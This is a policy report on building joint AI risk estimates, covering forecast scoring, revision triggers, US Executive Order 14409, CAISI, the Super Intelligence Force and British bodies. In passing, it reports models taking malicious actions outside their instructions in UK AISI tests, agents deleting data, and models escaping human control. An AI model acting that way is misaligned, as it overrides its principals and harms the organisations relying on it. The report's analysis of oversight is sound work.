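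PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure can look more precise than it is. Printing the word and the number together partly addresses this reasonable concern, and the number makes it possible to score the judgement against events.

### Scoring

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

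score = (f − o)²

Here *f* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% judgement above would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the attack happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

One result says little about a forecaster, so scorers take the average over many. Suppose two agencies make the same four forecasts:

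| Event | Bold agency | Cautious agency | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| B | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| C | 20% | 40% | No |
| D | 10% | 40% | No |
| Average score | 0.04 | 0.16 | |

The bold agency does much better. But if event D had happened, its average would have been 0.24, against 0.21 for the cautious agency, because a confident mistake raises the average a lot.

Analysts also get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 50%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

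For a joint estimate, it would help to score some judgements about capability and readiness separately. If the agencies predict ten long outages and forty occur, they need to know whether the models improved faster than expected or the hospitals patched their systems more slowly. If they had forecast each one, they could check which half of the estimate was wrong.

### What Canadian analysts achieved

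Most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). The best-known exception is Canadian. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports came from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat of Canada's Privy Council Office, according to the government's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* data set. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, often next to a phrase such as "very unlikely", and subject experts later established what had happened.

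The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who forecast the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts did better mainly because they were good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes adjusted them to fit the outcomes better, moving 75% up to 90% and 25% down to 10%. This cut the average gap between the probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tuned the adjustment on these same forecasts, so it might improve a new set less. Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Tetlock suspect that constant warnings against overconfidence push analysts into the opposite error.

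Many forecasts were too vague to score properly. About a fifth of those with numbers had unclear outcomes, and about 16% of forecasts had no numbers because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% would have raised the average score to 0.097, which is still good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the forecasts used only words. The researchers could code 2,013 of the 3,622, and these were again accurate and underconfident.

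If a judgement gives no probability, scorers can try to infer one later. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a method for scoring vaguely worded forecasts and applies it to ten public documents, including the key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, with reasonably good results. But the commentary *Too soon to tell* found a problem in a later study in which readers inferred probabilities from intelligence reports. The readers' answers correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so the scores may have reflected the readers' views as much as the reports' content. It is safer for drafters to state the probability themselves.

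The Canadian record may not carry over to AI. Its forecasts were about geopolitics, where a forecast such as "neither country will start a war in the next six months" is usually right. Technology can be harder to forecast. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs predicted by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. That is a demanding test of commercial success over 10 to 15 years, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of next year's cyberattacks. UK AISI's failed prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy is more relevant, but it is only one case. The Canadian correction makes every forecast more extreme, so agencies shouldn't apply it to their own AI forecasts until they have a scored record of them. If those forecasts are overconfident, the correction would make them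 less accurate.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

Suppose the agencies say that a wave of hospital outages is 80% likely, the hospitals patch their systems, and no wave occurs. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though the warning may have prevented the outages. Mandel and Barnes could largely set this problem aside because intelligence analysts don't act on their own forecasts. But the signatories of a joint estimate would include bodies such as the NCSC, whose job is to persuade operators to act.

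One remedy is to make two conditional forecasts. The agencies might put the chance of a wave at 80% if most hospitals still take more than a month to patch, and at 25% if most take less than a week. If the hospitals speed up and no wave comes, the second forecast scores 0.06 and the first gets no score. This is fair to the agencies, but the 80% forecast that persuaded people to act remains untested.

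Agencies can partly test a warning by comparing the operators that acted on it with those that ignored it. For example, they might predict outages at 2% of weak hospitals that upgrade and 10% of those that don't. If 200 hospitals upgrade and 100 don't, and outages hit 4 of the 200 and 11 of the 100, the warning looks about right. If neither group has any outages, the agencies probably exaggerated the danger, and they shouldn't claim that the upgrades prevented it. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals that upgraded may be better run in other ways, and attackers may have turned to those that didn't.

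Agencies can also forecast events that better defences don't prevent, such as the number of attempted break-ins or the release of an open-weight model with a given ability. A hundred failed attempts against hospitals that had patched their systems would be good evidence that the threat was real. Without such forecasts, an agency could claim success whatever happened, citing an outage as proof that its warning was right or a quiet year as proof that people had acted on it.

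### When to revise

An estimate can also go wrong because it is old. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. It cut that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and in May it reported that newer models had exceeded both trends. Over one year, tasks become 2.8 times as long with a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 times as long with one of 4.7 months. If the February figure was right, a one-year estimate made in November was too low by about half within three months. The May results may have been a single jump or the start of a faster trend, but either would have been a reason to revisit the estimate.

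Frontier AI capabilities change too quickly for an annual schedule. The threat assessment used information available up to 14 March 2026, weeks before Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. ODNI and PHIA advise analysts to identify indicators that would change their judgements. A joint estimate could go further by committing the agencies to revise it when certain events occur.

| Event | What the agencies would reconsider |
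|---|---|
| A model passes a test that the estimate assumed no model could pass | The chance of a successful attack on each group of operators |
| An open-weight model matches abilities that the estimate treats as restricted | The number of attackers, and any allowance for developers' safeguards |
| A new measurement of the doubling time differs from the assumed one by a third | Every date in the estimate |
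| Median patching time, or the share of operators with tested recovery, changes by a quarter | The chance of success and the length of outages |
| Investigators trace serious harm to an AI agent that exceeded its instructions | The judgements on malfunction |
| An event happens that the estimate called very unlikely | The reasoning behind that judgement |
| Three months pass without any of these | Whether each judgement still stands |

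The thresholds are suggestions, and the agencies should set their own before publication, when nobody knows which way the evidence will move. Some of the events can lower the estimate. For example, if the median patching time fell by a quarter, the agencies would have to consider whether the risk had fallen too. A revision needn't mean the old judgement was a mistake, since one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen.

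Busy readers may stop paying attention if the agencies revise their judgements often. The agencies can limit this by reissuing only the judgements that have changed, each with a sentence explaining why.

They also need to keep the old versions for scoring. Suppose an agency gives an event a 20% chance for eleven months, raises it to 95% in the twelfth, and the event then happens. The last forecast alone scores an almost perfect 0.0025. Weighting each forecast by how long it stood gives a score of 0.59, which better reflects what a minister would have believed for most of the year.

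## Who does this work now in the United States and Britain

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest the United States has to a plan for gathering both kinds of evidence. It assigns work on what models can do to one group of agencies and work on the country's defences to an overlapping group, but it doesn't assign anyone to combine the results. Britain has no such order. Its main public bodies in this field publish more than their American counterparts, but they don't publish a combined judgement either.

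### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The tasks below come from the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the due dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Clause | Lead | Task | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of the government's most sensitive networks | 2 July |
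| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's networks | 2 July |
| 2(c) | CISA | Issue binding directives for civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states and infrastructure operators get such tools | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates patches | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for finding flaws with AI | 2 July |
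| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | 1 August |
| 4 | Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

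Section 2 is meant to improve readiness, but none of its clauses requires anyone to measure readiness. CISA could issue its directives on time and distribute every tool it has without finding out how many rural hospitals have restored their systems from backups in the past year.

An estimator would probably get the most from the Treasury's clearinghouse. If it recorded when each operator installed a patch, the government would have patching times for small utilities and community banks, which commercial data may well miss. But the order doesn't provide for such records, and participation is voluntary. Funding is also a problem, because the order relies on existing funds and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

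On the capability side, clause 3(a) directs the three lead agencies to set the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. That could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and argues that nobody outside would be equipped to catch the director's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers' money, but they hold contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

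Under clause 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The order doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before the public does, although that period determines how much they can patch. It also gives no criteria for choosing partners, so a small water utility can't tell whether it could qualify.

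Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days rather than 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Thirty days is long enough to run a test that already exists. For example, UK AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would take about eight days if run one after another at the median time. But building Zero Energy took five months, so the NSA needs its hardest tests ready before a model arrives. The shorter window also leaves less time to investigate confusing results, such as the three incompatible time horizons that METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol.

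Section 3 gives the NSA no power to stop a release, whatever it finds. Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have roles in both halves of the order, the clearinghouse and the testing of models. Clause 2(c) also lets CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models for their own defence. Yet clause 3(a) mentions sharing the NSA's assessments only with AI developers and researchers. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can reliably break into a remote-access program popular with small hospitals. CISA's officials would probably hear of it and could warn the hospitals. But no clause requires them to find out how many hospitals use the program, how quickly those hospitals patch it and how many outages to expect, and then to agree on an answer with the NSA.

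Even an official who did all this would have only part of a joint estimate, because Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. It leaves out biology and AI agents that malfunction inside the organisations using them.

### What the agencies delivered

The administration appears to have finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

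Officials briefed a handful of technology companies the next day and told them the framework would stay private. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the process. That would leave gaps in the capability evidence, probably for models from newer or smaller developers.

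Semafor's commentary *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that the government has little to hide yet because the science of AI safety is so young, and that the framework's real use is to give officials a head start on what is coming. This is plausible for the government's own planning, but the NSA's head start helps a hospital only if somebody passes on a warning. The commentary also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products. The government can download and test open-weight models from China without anyone's permission, but somebody has to be responsible for doing so.

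OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether they took part. Outsiders therefore can't list the models the government has reviewed, let alone those it has designated.

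Less is public about the progress of Section 2. On 9 July, a week after the clearinghouse was due, the Congressional Research Service still described the clearinghouse as a plan that could strengthen defences if the agencies supplied timely intelligence that operators could act on. CISA has the best claim to write the readiness half of an estimate because it houses the National Risk Management Center, which leads AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure, but it is short of staff. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide written in June, reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

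### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Before the order, most of the government's testing work with developers went through CAISI, which the Biden administration had founded as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests. CAISI signed further agreements with developers in May 2026.

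In November 2024 the centre also set up the first standing arrangement for sharing this work in the United States, the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brought in the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, whose members could pool expertise in fields from hacking to nuclear weapons. However, the taskforce focused on the models. CISA took part through Homeland Security, but its role was to test models, not to provide evidence about the readiness of water utilities.

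Executive Order 14409 gave the centre only a small role. NIST is one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult, and Horizon describes reports that some evaluation work might be moving to the NSA. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do this work. An estimate would benefit from both a civilian centre, which can deal with hospitals and publish its methods more easily, and the NSA, which has far more hackers and knows more about real attackers.

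In the autumn, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September that required the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

The centre's other problems are more serious. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been serving as the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders have therefore lost one of their few sources of government-run tests, such as the centre's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed American models. The centre can still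 send its results to other agencies, so the halt in publication need not harm a joint estimate directly.

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Another reported figure is $15 million. The two figures may refer to different years or include different funding, but UK AISI's budget is at least five times as large as either.

In the same 8 November article, two anonymous former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

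Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A director with influence in the White House might persuade the Treasury and CISA to share their data, which a small office in the Commerce Department would struggle to do. But that director might also hesitate to report that a favoured company's safeguards had failed.

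The informality is a problem on either view. If staff pass on their findings in conversation rather than through an official channel, there may be no record of what they found or who changed it, and a later auditor may be unable to tell whether evidence or politics changed a judgement. Useful signs would be whether the centre resumes publishing, whether any of its reports are unwelcome to a large American developer, and whether it gets a permanent director and a larger budget.

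### The reporting duty of 2024

The United States once had a rule that would have produced regular official reports on frontier models. In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that told the Commerce Department's institute to report to the president within 270 days and at least once a year after that. In each report, the institute had to summarise the results of safety tests on frontier models, state whether it had thought further protection necessary, and assess how good the testing methods were.

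The yearly report to the president would have summarized capability and safeguards, but not the readiness of operators. It would still have been valuable, because it would have had a deadline and a named author, and readers could have compared each report with the previous year's.

The duty seems to have lapsed in practice. The first report would have been due in July 2025, six months after President Trump took office. By then he had revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of everything done under it. His National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, dated 5 June 2026, now covers many of the same subjects. Horizon notes that it does not mention the Commerce Department.

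Under the new memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI, and the NSA helps lead a strategy for managing AI risk in the national security agencies. These duties allow analysts to study how well China's models might attack American networks, but they don't cover studying how much harm an American criminal could do with an American model, or how many American hospitals would recover.

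### The Super Intelligence Force

The American body with the broadest remit is now the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. His post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), makes the Force responsible for the government's dealings with "Critical Infrastructure Providers" and "Super Intelligence Companies", the two groups whose evidence a joint estimate needs.

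Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent among the members. It also lists the investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice among the outside participants. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

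According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. This is a limited drawback for the chair of a joint estimate, who mostly has to make agencies share evidence and settle their disagreements. As intelligence director, he already oversees people whose job is to do this. He would still need technical staff who can tell a strong test result from a weak one.

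According to the Journal, the Force's charter requires it to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibility for it. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027, and the Force had published nothing by early December. It must also review how agencies learn of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to respond better under existing law. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave managing the risks mainly to industry. The Force could continue beyond 120 days, or an agency could take over its functions.

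At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force divided up the work. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will study the risks, with help from experts including Nobel laureates. Separate committees will handle incident reporting and response, the protection of critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. The split is sensible, but it puts the study of risk in one group and the knowledge of infrastructure in another. Unless somebody brings them together before the report is due, the Force could repeat the order's omission.

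The choice of the science council also raises a question of independence. Sacks co-chairs it, and Horizon lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among its members. They know the industry well, but they stand to lose money if the study leads to restrictions on it. The Force has a similar conflict, since its first stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton argues that being first will make the risks easier to address. That may be true of threats from foreign rivals, but being first does little to help an organization whose own AI system fails, such as a clinic whose scheduling agent deletes appointments.

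A report on "risks and opportunities" could also be little more than a list, as the sector assessments of 2024 were. Two weeks after the launch, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the Force as focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. A legal report on that subject could be useful without giving any probabilities.

Still, a Justice Department task force could produce some of the missing data. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force, which was announced on 5 November and is the department's main point of contact with the Force. It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI. If it does so consistently, the government will have a running count of suspected AI crimes. The count would miss unreported attacks and foreign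 criminals whom nobody investigates, but it would be better than guessing the number of attempts. A working system for reporting incidents would also let agencies check how accurate their forecasts were.

### The British arrangements

In Britain, four sets of officials hold most of the evidence or the machinery for a joint estimate.

| Body | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, part of the science and technology department | Tests of frontier models | Evidence on how well British organisations defend themselves |
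| NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Knowledge of attackers, incidents and common weaknesses | Up-to-date, comparable data on every operator |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Tests of banks' defences and recovery, and data on their use of AI | Authority over hospitals or water companies |
| Cabinet Office | A national assessment that compares very different risks | Its own evidence on models |

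UK AISI and the NCSC cooperate most visibly, as in their companion posts on Zero Energy. But each body wrote only its own post, so readers cannot tell whether UK AISI agreed with the NCSC's "perhaps likely".

British officials can measure readiness best in finance. Under a scheme called CBEST, specialist testers attack the live systems of major financial firms, using methods drawn from intelligence about real attackers. Supervisors also require banks to set the longest disruption they could tolerate in each important service, such as payments, and since March 2025 banks have had to be able to stay within those limits. An estimator can test a bank against these limits, whereas a hospital might offer only a general assurance.

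The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also surveyed firms about AI in 2024. Of those firms, 75% said they already used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The answers are self-reported and old by the standards of this field, but most of the American agencies lacked this kind of data when they wrote their sector assessments.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specific to AI. Such a test could measure capability and readiness together. For example, a CBEST team could use a frontier model to attack a bank while its usual security staff were on duty, and record how far the model got and how long the bank took to recover. The results would cover only one bank and one model, but they would need much less adjustment than a score from an undefended test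 network. The main objection is safety, since UK AISI has caught models taking malicious actions outside their instructions in its own tests, and such actions would be dangerous in a bank's live payment system.

Britain's national risk assessment comes closest to a mechanism for producing joint estimates. Government departments describe a reasonable worst case for each risk they are responsible for, then rate its likelihood and impact on common scales. The Cabinet Office keeps the full assessment secret and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Ministers can use the assessment to compare a flood with a cyberattack on the health service, much as a joint estimate would let them compare the AI risk to hospitals with the AI risk to water companies.

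AI is hard to fit into this system because it makes many other emergencies more likely rather than being a single event. The 2023 register treated it as a *chronic risk*, a long-term problem without a score for likelihood and impact, and in 2025 the government moved such risks into a separate analysis. If better models double the chance of a serious attack on hospitals, the increase belongs in the entry for hospitals, where readers may be unable to separate it from the effect of ageing computers or a new criminal gang. An estimator would have to go through every affected entry and judge how much of the risk came from AI. The Cabinet Office could have the departments it already works with do this, using UK AISI's results as a common starting point.

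Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together senior officials from the intelligence agencies and several departments, also has experience writing joint judgements. It usually covers foreign affairs and security threats, so it would need the health department and other departments responsible for infrastructure to supply evidence on readiness. The committee or the secret risk assessment may already combine some of this material, but if so, the operators who would have to act on the result can't read it.

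## Proposed institutions for a single estimate

A government that wanted a joint estimate would have to create a body to write it or give the job to an existing one. Several research groups and one AI company have proposed institutions that could do this. Most of the proposals had other aims, such as warning defenders sooner or testing models better, so the institutions would produce very different things.

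Five questions help to compare the proposals:

- Would the institution get developers' evidence about their models?
- Would it learn how ready deployers and operators are?
- Could its staff read secret intelligence?
- Would it be independent of people who promote AI?
- Could it publish?

Most of the American proposals call the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI, because they predate its latest renaming.

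### Intelligence agencies in the lead

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in May 2026, recommends that the White House make ODNI the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risk. ODNI would contribute classified intelligence about threats, and CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies' risk reports and outside evaluations. ODNI would then send warnings to CISA, other agencies and companies, at whatever classification level each could receive.

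ODNI would also work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director on a list of signs that AI models are approaching a dangerous capability. Officials would agree in advance on responses to these signs, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defence.

The result would be a series of warnings, with no overall judgement of how much harm to expect. Rosen and Covino also propose that CISA and the NSA use AI to test the defences of federal networks, and that national laboratories help infrastructure operators find and fix flaws. Both projects would produce good evidence of defenders' readiness, but Rosen and Covino don't ask anyone to send it to ODNI.

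The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* gives the lead to the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that produces National Intelligence Estimates. The council would work with a new office for economic security and emerging technology to write regular "net assessments" comparing American technology with that of other countries. It would draw on private companies' knowledge and brief Congress and the public every year.

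These assessments would help the United States compete with China, and the proposal does not cover the readiness of hospitals or banks. But their format would suit a joint estimate, which also compares two sides: what attackers can do with AI models, and what their targets can withstand. The council could compare a Chinese open-weight model's capabilities with the defences of American water utilities if someone gave it data on the utilities.

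### A stronger civilian centre

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" inside the Commerce Department. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The centre would have its own high-security computers, cut off from outside networks, so that staff could examine a model's inner workings without exposing it to theft. It would report to Congress every year on its performance and risk assessments.

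The direct line to the president would help because nobody in the government currently has to listen to CAISI's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in the government's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the line is for emergency warnings, which suit a sudden danger better than the slower work of comparing hospitals with water utilities. FAS divides the new centre into evaluation, emergency response and research, and assigns none of the three to study operators.

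The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out the tasks that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it in July 2025. CAISI's current funding is about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. This combination probably explains why published figures for the centre's budget differ.

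| Purpose | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running evaluations and tracking the field | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Computing, contracts, support staff and overheads | About $32 million |

IFP also priced a basic version at $26 million, close to the $27 million in the president's budget request for 2027. It could run the main tests but would do little to help set up a proposed AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, utilities and other operators would report AI-enabled attacks and flaws to the AI-ISAC, which would alert the others.

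Those reports would be the closest thing to readiness data in any of the American proposals. They would help estimate two terms of the misuse formula, the number of attempts and the chance of success. But they would not cover operators that nobody has attacked yet, and a clinic might not realise that its attacker had used AI.

In August 2026, IFP also proposed how to divide the work among agencies. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, and CAISI would supply evaluations and advice to the agencies that manage particular risks, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology, CISA and the NSA for hacking, and the Treasury for finance. Intelligence agencies would concentrate on foreign AI and on threats to American AI companies.

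IFP also wants some CAISI staff to work inside the developers. That would give the centre much better evidence, including on models that companies use only internally. In a related but riskier idea, CAISI could sign contracts with developers to support their safety work, for example by subsidising their safety teams' computing. The work might be valuable, but an official who pays for a company's safety team may be reluctant to report that the team has failed.

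OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI for testing before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Companies would publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

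That would produce a public result for every major new American model, which no American body now provides. OpenAI wants each evaluation to cover the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the "resulting risk profile of the deployed system". A tester can't work out the level of risk from the capabilities and safeguards without knowing about the organisations exposed. OpenAI covers those organisations' defences in a separate chapter of the blueprint, on resilience, where it calls for investment in protecting infrastructure but doesn't propose measuring the results or sharing them with CAISI.

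*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, identifies problems that other civilian designs would share. The clearances and data-sharing arrangements that would let CAISI use classified intelligence in its evaluations don't yet exist in usable form. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that this may be the quickest way to fill gaps in the government's knowledge, but points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

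*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, Center for a New American Security, November 2025) proposes pairing a stronger CAISI with a working group on AI and national security. The White House's science office and the National Security Council would lead the group, which would report regularly to Congress on emerging risks and policy options. The group would give agencies a place to combine their evidence. The paper also recommends regular exercises in which officials and companies talk through an AI emergency. These would give some evidence of readiness, though less than a test in which a real system is switched off.

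### Warnings sent to the agencies that can act

A third group of proposals would leave the expertise where it is and improve how information is shared. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. *Finders*, such as developers and outside testers, would report a dangerous capability to a government *coordinator*. The coordinator would pass the important reports to *defenders*, the agencies and companies able to respond.

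FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* turned this into a plan for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, would coordinate the system. It would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Working groups led by agencies with the right expertise would check each threat and plan a response.

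In the plan's main example, a company finds that its new model can discover and exploit software flaws without help. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems, then arranges for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and patch those flaws.

Of all the parts of the American designs, this one comes closest to combining capability with readiness, because CISA would have to find out who runs the old systems. But the groups would produce responses to single threats and would have no duty to estimate the total harm. FAS also organises them by type of danger, so the group on hacking and the group on models that escape human control would both have reason to study a hospital, but neither would be responsible for estimating its overall risk.

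The plan relied partly on reports that developers owed the bureau under the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. FAS had warned that the next administration might overturn this requirement and wanted Congress to put it into law. Any reporting law would also need a workable definition of what must be reported. Khan notes that Congress passed an act in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at infrastructure companies, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

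### A one-off commission

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recommends that the president of the European Commission order a single report on Europe's preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful mental work. The proposed report would be modelled on the one on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. A lead author with technical credibility and high political standing would work with a small team of experts, be free to reach independent conclusions and, ideally, finish within six months. The author would then present the report to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet.

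Unlike most of the American plans, this one would make readiness a central subject. The report would cover how Europe can prepare the institutions that defend it, including cybersecurity units, pandemic agencies and the police. But Negele and colleagues use "preparedness" broadly, and much of their own assessment of Europe covers its position in the AI industry, such as its roughly 5% share of the world's AI computing. A country with plenty of AI chips could still have poorly prepared hospitals, so the commission would need separate evidence on operators.

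A distinguished outsider can say things that an agency would avoid, and a deadline forces a conclusion. However, the report would immediately start to go out of date. At the rate that UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 while the team was at work. A single report also can't build a record of forecasts to score. It might be most useful as a first edition that a permanent body then updates.

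### The designs compared

| Design | Developers' evidence | Readiness | Secret intelligence | Independence from AI's promoters | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI as fusion point (Rosen and Covino) | Through CAISI | Silent on collecting it | Yes | Mixed: ODNI's director also chairs a task force meant to keep America ahead in AI | Mostly restricted warnings |
| Net assessments (Special Competitive Studies Project) | Whatever companies contribute | Silent | Yes | Weak: the purpose is to help America compete | Yes, every year |
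| CAISI+ (FAS) | Yes, from its own tests | Silent | Yes, with its own secure computers | Mixed: public money, but a department that promotes business | Yearly report to Congress |
| $84 million CAISI (IFP) | Yes, from its own tests | Partial: operators' reports of attacks | Yes | Mixed: same department, and perhaps contracts with developers | Yes |
| Compulsory testing (OpenAI) | Yes, before release | Silent on measuring it | Yes, if agencies share | Mixed: developers help to devise the methods | Yes, by the developers |
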